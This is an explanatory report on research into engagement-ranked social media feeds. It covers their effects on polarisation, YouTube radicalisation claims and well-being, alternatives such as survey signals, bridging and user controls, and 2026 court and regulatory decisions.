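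People taken off the algorithmic feed spent substantially less time on both platforms. Their political attitudes and affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) did not detectably change. Other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts, or posts from politically like-minded sources, and didn't change attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

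The null result is solid evidence that replacing these algorithms with a chronological feed for a few months does little to reduce polarisation. It is weaker evidence that what people see has no effect on them. The chronological feed showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook it also showed them less uncivil language. The effects of these changes on users' attitudes could have cancelled out.

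### Switching X's algorithm on

People who leave an algorithm after years of using it may keep the habits and opinions they formed under it, so a better test would also include people who weren't using it at the start. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could do this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they recruited active American users, about a quarter of whom were on the chronological feed. They randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

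The table gives the effects in percentage points. Each column compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed there.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
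| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. The second column has the larger sample (3,759 people started on the algorithmic feed and 1,206 on the chronological one), so a lack of data doesn't explain the difference. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. Affective polarisation and party loyalty didn't change in either group.

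Gauthier and colleagues attribute the shift to what the algorithm showed. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes (13,212 against 2,781), as expected of a system that selects for engagement. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common there and liberal posts 3 percent more common. Posts from political activists were 27 percent more common, while posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common.

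People who had switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. This affected their chronological feeds, which show posts from the accounts a user follows. By the end of the study, these feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. The confidence interval is wide, but the finding would explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people who leave it still follow the accounts it led them to.

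Another possible explanation is that people on the chronological feed, who had chosen it over X's default algorithmic feed, might react differently to the same posts. They were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that this adjustment can't rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

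The experiment also tested X's whole algorithm, so it can't show how much of the conservative tilt came from predicting engagement. It took place after Elon Musk bought the company, and the researchers note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. But they cite earlier research that found the same tilt in the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, long before the purchase. The effect on opinions appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, so an algorithm that promoted content from both sides might have a quite different effect.

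### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between feeds changes thousands of posts at once, so it is hard to know what caused an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). They used a browser extension to rearrange X's algorithmic feed as it loaded, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. *Science* later published the study, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

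A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. It labelled a post as hostile if the post expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw. The 1,256 participants were all American Democrats or Republicans. In the summer of 2024, they used X for three days with no changes and then for a week in one of two parallel experiments. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In the other, it added hostile posts that agreed with the user's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

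| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 727 | 529 |
| Hostile content seen, compared with the control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects on warmth are small, and both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). Piccardi and colleagues equate the effects with at least three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties, which implies that Americans cool towards the other party by only about 0.7 degrees a year. The strongest reason to believe the result is that the two experiments, with different participants, moved feelings in opposite directions. Most participants noticed no change in their feeds, so few can have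 been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Oddly, a 23 percent increase in hostile content had as large an effect as a 91 percent reduction. The added posts all supported the user's own side, which may have made them more persuasive. The estimates are also imprecise, so the true effects could differ considerably in size.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their figures don't quite justify their suggestion that any effect is probably small. Participants shown fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in their control group. Those shown more hostile posts reshared 1.07 percent, compared with 0.52 percent in theirs. These differences could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a fall of more than a third in resharing, which a company would care a lot about.

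### Why the results on politics differ

How the feed was changed probably matters more than how long the experiment lasted. The shortest of these three experiments changed feelings towards the other party, while the two longer ones did not. Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all the hostile posts and left the rest of the feed alone, whereas a chronological feed still contains plenty of hostile posts. Milli and colleagues found that algorithmic and chronological feeds differed in hostility by only 0.24 SD.

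Gauthier and colleagues directly tested whether switching X's algorithm on increases affective polarisation and found no effect, with a fairly precise estimate. Two other findings suggest that it should, because engagement ranking selects more hostile posts and hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents. Perhaps the algorithm adds too little hostility to have a measurable effect over seven weeks, but the large response to a 23 percent increase counts against that explanation, so the disagreement remains partly unresolved.

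The results also depend on which outcome is measured. People's feelings about the other party may be hard to change because they have held them for years, while their views of a current investigation can change with the news they see. Gauthier and colleagues measured both and found effects only on the second. Finally, the platforms differed. X's algorithm in 2023 promoted one side's activists, which could push opinions in a clear direction, while Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms in 2020 changed the mix of content in several ways at once.

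If the effects last because of the accounts people follow, a chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline. Users who have spent years with an algorithm already follow some accounts because of it. Their chronological feeds therefore reflect some of its influence, and comparing them with algorithmic feeds will understate the total effect. This applies to the Facebook and Instagram experiment and, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge, to the comparison of tweets.

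### Time spent and well-being

The experiments' findings on time spent are more consistent. The Meta users spent much less time on the platforms without the algorithm. On X, 82 percent of people who switched to the algorithm used the site at least as much as before, against 77 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A broader index of engagement was about 0.06 standard deviations lower for people who switched the algorithm off, but that difference could be due to chance.

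Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on well-being, even though people used the ranked feed more. This is evidence against strong claims that ranking makes people miserable, at least among adults on X over seven weeks, and against the assumption that people use a ranked feed more because it improves their lives.

Users' moods while they scroll are easier to change. In the experiment with hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues found effects on anger and sadness in short surveys inside the feed, but no significant effect on any emotion when participants looked back over the whole week. A feed can therefore make people angrier while they scroll without making them remember the week as an angrier one.

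### The claim that YouTube radicalises its viewers

The best-known accusation against a recommender is that it promotes extreme content. In a 2018 opinion piece for the *New York Times*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube kept recommending stronger versions of whatever people were watching. She wrote that videos of Trump rallies led to white supremacist rants, and videos about jogging to ones about ultramarathons. YouTube, she concluded, "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

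Recommendations can radicalise people on a large scale only if they lead towards extreme videos, people who weren't looking for such videos follow them, and watching changes what those people believe. Early research mostly examined the recommendations themselves. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* covers seven studies of extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender. In one of them, users could get from counter-extremism material to extremist videos within two clicks, though hardly anyone may follow such a path.

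*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon et al., 2023) tested whether recommendations become more extreme as users follow them. The study used sock puppets, automated accounts that imitate users with particular politics, and rated videos from −1 for the far left to +1 for the far right. As far-right accounts followed the recommendations, the average video moved from 0.77 to 0.79. For far-left accounts, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79. The recommendations matched the accounts' politics from the start and became only slightly more extreme, which fits the idea of a filter bubble much better than Tufekci's account of constant escalation.

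YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline content, and said this halved the time people spent watching such content from recommendations. Nearly all the evidence described here comes from after that change, so it can't show that Tufekci was wrong about the system of 2018.

### Who watches extreme channels?

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension that logged their viewing and the recommendations YouTube showed them. Most took part for about four months in the second half of 2020. The researchers used experts' lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which give a platform to discredited views. The second category is broad and includes Joe Rogan's channel, which accounted for over a fifth of the time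 that participants spent on alternative channels.

Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and only 6 percent watched anything from an extremist one. Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist videos. People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85 percent of extremist views, and people who already subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of alternative views. About half of the views came from links outside YouTube, only slightly more than for ordinary videos.

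Many of the participants had answered a survey in 2018, so Chen and colleagues could compare their viewing in 2020 with their attitudes two years earlier. Hostility towards women was the best predictor of how long people spent watching alternative videos. The model predicted less than half a minute a week for people with the lowest hostility score and over six hours for those with the highest. This suggests that the attitudes usually came before the 2020 viewing, though some people may have acquired them from earlier viewing.

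To measure how often people fell into a "rabbit hole", the researchers applied four conditions in turn:

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The user followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video was from a more extreme category than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The user didn't subscribe to its channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
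| The user didn't subscribe to any channel in that category | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Rabbit holes are rare by this definition, but 3 percent of participants is not negligible on a site with around two billion users. The definition is also strict. If a viewer finds an extremist channel through a recommendation, subscribes, and then spends months following recommendations to similar channels, only what she did before subscribing counts, although her later viewing is what people usually mean by a rabbit hole. Subscriptions are good evidence of what someone wants to watch now, but not of how that interest developed.

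Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, gave bots (automated accounts) the viewing histories of real users. When a bot with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon "forgot" that history, as Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) put it in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. If the system adapts that quickly, a person who keeps getting extreme recommendations is probably still choosing extreme videos. The experiment can't show how hard it would be for a person to switch to moderate videos, because people, unlike bots, can be tempted by extreme ones.

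### Matching people with what they already believe

The recommender may still add something of its own. Bisbee and colleagues isolated its contribution by taking away users' choices. Between late October and early December 2020, they asked 361 American YouTube users to log in to their own accounts, start from a randomly chosen video and move through 20 videos. At each step, the user had to click on the recommendation in an assigned position, such as the second in the list. Differences between people's recommendations therefore had to come from the data YouTube already had about them.

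Participants who most doubted the legitimacy of the presidential election saw about eight more recommendations for videos about election fraud, out of roughly 410 recommendations each, than those who doubted it least. Most of the extra videos either endorsed Trump's false claims or reported them neutrally. Among participants who shared their viewing histories, the difference persisted when the researchers controlled for those histories.

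This is good evidence that YouTube matched the videos to the people most likely to believe them, but the effect was small, at about 2 percent of recommendations. The participants came from Facebook adverts and were mostly Democrats, so the study is weak evidence of how common such recommendations were overall. Bisbee and colleagues also couldn't account for the channels people subscribed to. If a doubter had subscribed to a channel that began covering election fraud in November, YouTube may have recommended its videos just because she subscribed.

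It is hard to separate what the algorithm adds from what users seek, because even an unbiased recommender would show doubters more videos about fraud if they had watched more of them. The study recorded what YouTube recommended but didn't measure what people would have watched if left to choose. It also didn't test whether the videos strengthened anyone's doubts.

### Do slanted recommendations change opinions?

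Liu and colleagues tested that last step in four experiments with a total of 8,883 Americans. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, each participant watched an opening video and then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. Others got slanted lists, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that didn't. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

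The slanted lists changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. But on a scale of policy opinions from 0 to 1, nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were both in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. The experiments were large enough to reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04.

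Liu and colleagues call this arguably the most credible test of the theory so far. It is more realistic than assigning people a video to watch, but the treatment was weak. Participants chose at most four videos, so a change of 6 points is about a quarter of a video per session, and 12 points is about half a video. A difference that small is unlikely to change many minds about gun control.

The fourth experiment was a stronger test of the rabbit hole. It gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The increasingly extreme sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones, although moderates did move somewhat towards whichever side their videos supported.

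Recommendations also affected how long people stayed, sometimes lengthening visits and sometimes shortening them. In one minimum-wage experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer when given slanted lists. In the gun-control experiment, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner when given slanted lists. The researchers suspect that these moderates leaned liberal and disliked getting more conservative videos. If so, a system that optimises watch time could keep them longer by recommending something else.

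### What these designs can't detect

All of these studies could miss an effect that builds up over years. Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to tweets in a single sitting, and Liu and colleagues surveyed people straight after a session of about 23 minutes. The experiment with hostile posts ran for a week and ended with a survey the next day, so it can't show whether the change in feelings lasted or would have grown. The Facebook, Instagram and X experiments could detect changes over weeks or a few months, but most of their participants had already used the algorithms for a long time. Chen and colleagues observed people for months without changing anyone's recommendations, so they can't tell how the same people would have behaved without the recommendations. Studies that use sock puppets and other bots can show what a platform recommends, but not how the recommendations affect people's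 opinions.

Average effects can also hide large effects on a few people. If 0.6 percent of users do most of the extremist viewing, a sample of 2,700 would contain about 16 of them. Even if recommendations had greatly changed the views of all 16, the sample average would hardly have moved.

None of these designs can detect changes in what creators produce. When researchers alter the feeds of a few thousand participants, creators keep making posts for everyone else, and both groups get posts from the same supply. European political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards negative messages, and such an effect would reach the control group too.

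Suppose that 10 percent of posts in the chronological feed are angry and 15 percent in the algorithmic one (invented numbers). Creators notice that angry posts get seen more and write more of them, so a year later the figures are 20 and 25 percent. An experiment in either year would find that the algorithm raises the share of angry posts by 5 percentage points, even though it has also caused the share in the chronological feed to double.

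## Can a system optimise something better than engagement?

A platform can rank by something other than engagement only if it can put a number on that something for every candidate. If it asks a user whether a video was worth watching, her answer comes too late to decide whether to show it to her. The platform therefore has to predict the answer, as it predicts a click, and give the prediction a weight in the ranking score. Most proposals keep the engagement predictions and add to them:

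score = Σ w · P(behaviour) + v · (new prediction)

Much of the public knowledge about attempts to optimise something better than engagement comes from a one-day workshop that Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. The 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, who knew of tests their companies had never published. The report doesn't name the platforms behind the participants' claims, so outsiders can check only the claims that public or leaked documents also support.

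### Asking users

In an item-level survey, a platform asks a small random sample of users about one item, for example "Is this post worth your time?" Their answers are used as labels to train a model that predicts how other users would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

The predictions are weak because answers are sparse and opinions vary. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both followed a bell curve, actual answers for the tenth of items with the highest predictions would average only 0.35 standard deviations above the overall mean, compared with 1.75 if the predictions were perfect. Such weak predictions are little help in judging whether one viewer will be glad she watched one video, but they could still improve the average over thousands of recommendations.

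More answers would help with sparseness but not with response bias. Suppose a site asks 1,000 viewers about a video that half of them enjoyed (invented numbers). If 4 percent of the pleased viewers reply and 1 percent of the disappointed ones do, the site gets 20 good answers and 5 bad ones, and concludes that 80 percent enjoyed the video. Asking a million viewers would give the same 80 percent. If heavy users reply more often than occasional ones, the site can correct for it as it does for position, by dividing each group's answers by its response rate. It can't do this when people's opinions affect whether they reply, because it doesn't know the opinions of those who didn't.

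Survey wording also affects the answers. Workshop participants had found that users answer quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get users to choose anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey dealt with this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

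A company can partly determine the results of a user survey by choosing how to word the questions. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Such a question can make a demotion the company already wanted look like the users' decision.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 percent. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention (whether people keep using the site), but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this correlation.

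Broader attitudes are much harder to change. Ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations (SD) over one to six months. A simple experiment needs about 6,300 answers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 for a difference of 0.01 SD. A company could therefore improve users' answers about individual items for years without finding out whether those users were happier overall.

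Even honest answers reflect only what the respondent wants. The stated-preference ranking tested on Twitter, for instance, left attacks on the other side about as common as before.

### Treating value as a hidden variable

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, look for value in the log instead. They treat it as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation, and estimate its probability from everything the user did:

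P(user values the item | all her logged behaviours)

"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" estimates what users value from their behaviour. Its method needs one behaviour whose meaning is known, called the anchor. For Twitter notifications, the paper uses the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumes that people never press it on a notification they value.

In an invented example, people who have clicked on a notification they don't value press the button 2 percent of the time. Of the notifications that people clicked on, 0.8 percent led to a press. Only unvalued notifications can lead to a press, so 0.8/2 = 40 percent of them were unvalued, and people valued the other 60 percent. Of the notifications that people also replied to, only 0.2 percent led to a press, so 10 percent were unvalued and people valued 90 percent. A reply is therefore better evidence of value than a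 click, and no one had to choose a weight for either to find this out.

The log doesn't record who valued what, so the team estimated the 2 percent by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. These are rough guesses, so the results are more useful for ranking behaviours than for giving exact probabilities.

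The method also assumes that a press is equally strong evidence however the user came to make it, and that the model correctly describes which behaviours lead to others. The second assumption made a large difference when the team fitted the model to three days of data:

| Behaviour | Estimated probability of value, ignoring that people often click before pressing "See less often" | Allowing for it |
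|---|---|---|
| Clicked on the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched a video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Clicked on a link | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the first column, a click lowers the probability of value from its starting point of 0.5. People usually need to look at something before deciding they want less of it, so presses are more common after clicks. In the invented example, a model that used an average rate of 1 percent instead of 2 would estimate that 80 percent of the clicked notifications were unvalued.

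The full model also learned from combinations of behaviours, which a weighted sum can't do. If the user opened the notification from her phone's home screen, a long stay in the app afterwards raised the probability of value from 0.69 to 0.91. If she clicked on it inside the app, a long stay left the probability almost unchanged, at 0.64.

Milli and colleagues checked whether the order of the behaviours made sense, but reported no test in which the estimates ranked live notifications. The 0.93 for replies is somewhat doubtful, because the model does not distinguish someone who replies in anger and never presses "See less often" from someone who valued the tweet. The team rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" has a clearer meaning, but a user might press it because she gets too many notifications,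 even if she valued this one.

### Quality, and approval from both sides

A quality score rates the item itself, so it is the same for every user. Paid raters may assign the score, or a classifier may learn to predict it from their judgements. The platform can then use it to raise or lower the item's ranking score.

These scores have some of the best evidence on long-term effects. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and exceeded the comparison group's. Facebook did the reverse, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month those users saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues take these figures from a book and leaked documents, so few details are available,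 but the two companies' results agree.

Quality scores may also explain why the chronological feed in the 2020 Meta experiment contained more content from untrustworthy sources, since the default feed it replaced ranked by quality as well as engagement. The weakness of quality scores is that someone has to decide what counts as low quality, and people with different politics or tastes will disagree.

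Bridging is meant to avoid that decision by favouring items that opposed groups both approve of. In an invented example, 60 percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans would approve of post A, while 30 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans would approve of post B. If the groups are the same size, A has the higher average approval, at 32 percent against 27. A bridging score that multiplies the two rates would rank B higher, at 0.072 against 0.024.

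The platform doesn't need to know anyone's party. It can fit ratings with a formula such as:

rating = item's general appeal + rater's position × item's position

The positions are learned numbers, like those in an embedding. If only one side likes an item, the product of the positions accounts for its good ratings, so its general appeal stays low. An item gets high general appeal only if both sides rate it well. Twitter's Community Notes, which lets users add context to other people's posts, also estimates the axis that most divides people and favours notes with support on both sides of it. Twitter's researchers found that people rated such notes more helpful and that the notes did better at correcting false information.

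Bridging is easier to apply to notes than to a whole feed, because raters judge whether a note helps, whereas people can approve of a post for any reason. A picture of a kitten will do well with both parties, but a post about an injustice to a small group may do badly because few people outside the group care about it. A feed that relied heavily on bridging could therefore be pleasant but not very informative.

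### Trials of bridging and related feeds

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 Americans from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts on Facebook, X and Reddit, while a control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

| Ranking | What it did | Detectable fall in polarisation on its own? |
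|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts whose language showed compassion, curiosity, reasoning and similar qualities | No |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, attacks and outrage | Yes |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | No |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | No |
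| Add News | Added news from 95 credible sources with varied politics, matched to the user's interests | Yes |

The first two rankings scored posts on their language. Only Diverse Approval was bridging in the strict sense, because it ranked posts by approval across groups, but it relied on a language model's estimates of that approval. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence about strict bridging.

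Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences. Well-being, knowledge of the news and empathy for the other side didn't detectably change.

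The fall in polarisation is small, and it was one of ten main outcomes. Ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time. But the fall agrees with what Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if platforms adopted such rankings, partly because creators would adapt to them. This is plausible but untested. Their claim that polarisation can fall without a loss of engagement holds for X but not for Facebook or Reddit.

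Another trial, summarised by Northwestern University (2026), used the social network Bluesky, where people can install feeds designed by others. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 users got one of three feeds at random: engagement-based, chronological, or "diversified extremity". The diversified feed reduces the influence of politically extreme accounts, which engagement ranking tends to amplify. It does not assess the content of posts, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content and made users worse at judging what others considered normal. The other two feeds both gave users a positive experience, so some of the benefit may come from dropping engagement ranking.

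### Letting users choose

A platform could also ask people directly what they want to see. Some settings filter out a topic or an account before ranking. Others provide labels for training a model. Facebook, for example, trained a model to predict which posts a user would dismiss with the "X" in the corner, and ranked those posts lower. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3 percent, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent.

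The main difficulty is that few people use such controls. Most platforms at the workshop said that a few percent of their users did, not counting those who only follow accounts. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 percent did so, but when it hid them by default, 35 percent left them hidden. One platform increased use of its controls as much as tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons.

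People who don't use feed controls may still be unhappy with their feeds. Moehring and colleagues cite research showing that the controls are hard to find and often seem to have little or no effect. TikTok said in 2026 that users can shape what they see through "more than a dozen tools", according to Truthout's *TikTok Algorithm Favored Conservative Content in 2024 POTUS Race, Study Suggests*. But the number of tools doesn't show how many people use them or how well they work.

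Choosing whom to follow may also have less effect on what people see than it used to. Meta said in a court filing that people spend only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends or accounts they follow, according to Prosocial Design Network's *Prosocial Design After Social Media* (2026). Meta had a reason to stress low figures, because it was arguing in an antitrust case that it is no longer really a social media company.

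Language models make it possible for users to describe the feed they want in plain words. A user could ask for "more tennis coaching and fewer arguments about tennis", and the model would score each candidate item on how well it fits the request. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a tool by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Michael Bernstein, who worked on the experiment with hostile posts on X, thinks the software from that experiment could also let users control their own ranking (Zaske, 2026, *Social Media Research Tool Lowers the Political Temperature*). WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes how researchers have worked with Meta on a version of Facebook's feed that responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

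Such a description is closer to a reflective preference than a click is, because the user has to think about what she wants. But she also has to write it down, and workshop participants doubted that people who rarely press a button would write sentences for an assistant.

### When users coordinate

Some people use their clicks and likes to change what others see. Of 100 users surveyed in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026), 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this reason. On TikTok, groups of readers have organised to promote books by authors they believe the algorithm suppresses.

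The paper explains why this can work. Suppose 100 readers each give a bestseller a rating of 1, and 20 others each give a niche book the same rating (invented numbers). The recommender looks for patterns in the ratings and measures each pattern's strength by its singular value, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings. The bestseller's pattern has a strength of √100 = 10, and the niche book's is √20, or about 4.5. If the system has too little data to learn any pattern weaker than 4.7, it will miss the niche one and recommend the bestseller to everybody.

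Now 50 of the bestseller's fans also give the niche book a rating of 0.5. This strengthens the weaker pattern to about 4.9, so the system learns it, and the 20 readers get the book they wanted. The 50 helpers still get the bestseller because they rated it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the system would have recommended it to them as well.

Fedorova and colleagues also simulated such a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the campaign involved 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than any real movement could expect to recruit.

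In the model, a successful campaign can also benefit the platform it protests against, because the helpers engage more than they otherwise would. People with worse aims can use the same methods to report or block an opponent's posts together. Some platforms respond by limiting how much such signals count, or by giving each user a trust score. These defences could also weaken a campaign like the readers'.

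### When is a better proxy worth having?

The general objection to all these signals is that any measure becomes less reliable once a system optimises it. This is partly statistical, because a ranker that picks the highest of several hundred predictions tends to pick items whose value it has overestimated. Creators also learn what the ranker rewards, and staff learn which changes improve their team's figures.

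Relying on replies may have caused problems at X, even though a reply takes more effort than a like and so looks like better evidence of interest. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reports on a study of 715 American users, which found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with their values. One of the researchers, Ziv Epstein, suspects this is because the algorithm learns so much from replies, many of them angry. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, agreed that predicted replies had been the largest cause of such posts. He said X had since multiplied the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which had greatly reduced the problem. No independent test has confirmed this, and creators may find a way round the new rule.

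Some proxies are better than others. Watch time introduced a bias towards long videos, but it still helped identify titles that misled people into clicking. A new signal helps most when its errors differ from those of the signals already in the score, and when the easiest way for a creator to raise it is to make something people value. Surveys meet both conditions fairly well. Creators can beg for good answers, as many now beg for likes, but they can't tell which viewers the platform will ask.

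A company can also keep one measure out of the ranking score and use it only to check the results. For example, a librarian who buys books to increase loans can ask a few readers each year whether they finished the books they borrowed. The check stops being useful if anyone starts choosing books to improve the answers.

Moehring and colleagues propose a check of this kind. Each year, a platform would stop updating the system for a random group of users, called a holdout group, for at least 12 months. It would then compare them with everyone else on how many still used the site, what they said in surveys, and measures of harm such as conflict. The platform would have to publish the results. An independent auditor would check the experiment, because a company could let the old version decay to make its new one look better.

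This would detect slow damage that a two-week A/B test misses, but it measures only the changes made during the year, so a system that was already harmful could pass every time. Staying on a site is also a poor sign of value for someone who can't stop using it. And like other experiments that compare groups of users, the test would miss changes in what creators make.

Outside researchers can't easily run such tests. Browser extensions require engineers and willing users, and platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to data, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) points out.

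### What a business gives up

Companies typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos would probably have failed such a test, since watch time was still down after three weeks. Suppose, for illustration, that a change lowers watch time by 0.5 percent for three months and then raises it by 0.2 percent. The company would need another seven and a half months to recover the lost watch time. A manager whose targets cover a single quarter has little reason to wait that long, even if the change would eventually pay off.

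Giving up engagement ranking altogether reduces use much more. In the 2020 experiment, people who were switched to a chronological feed spent 20 percent less time on Facebook and 10 percent less on Instagram over three months. Twitter users who had been kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Platforms therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep the engagement predictions and add better signals to the score.

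A service may never recover some of the lost viewing time. If a viewer would rather watch for half an hour than for two hours, a system that served her well would show her fewer adverts every day. She might keep her account longer as a result, but that would have to make up for losing three-quarters of her daily viewing. A subscription service could easily accept this because she pays the same fee either way. A site funded by advertising would probably lose money on her, and a better measure of what she values would make that loss clearer without preventing it.

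## What have courts and regulators said about engagement-based feeds?

Legal complaints about social media often combine design features with the ranking objective. Design features include autoplay, notifications and endless scroll, which loads more items whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. The ranking objective is the quantity that the system is designed to increase, such as watch time. A platform can change either without changing the other, for example by ending a feed ranked by watch time after twenty videos, so a court can find fault with only one of them.

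The main decisions of 2026 also differ in legal standing:

| Decision | Standing | What it requires of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google, March | Jury verdict in one user's case | Nothing |
| California's SB 976, ruling of 5 August | Statute, which a judge refused to suspend | No personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents |
| New Mexico order against Meta, 6 August | Judge's order after a trial; Meta says it will appeal | Nothing |
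| Meta's agreement with American states, 26 August | Settlement; Meta denies the claims | The option of a non-personalised feed for minors |
| European Commission on TikTok, 6 February and 6 November | Preliminary findings, which TikTok disputes | Possibly less use of viewing time, if the Commission confirms them |

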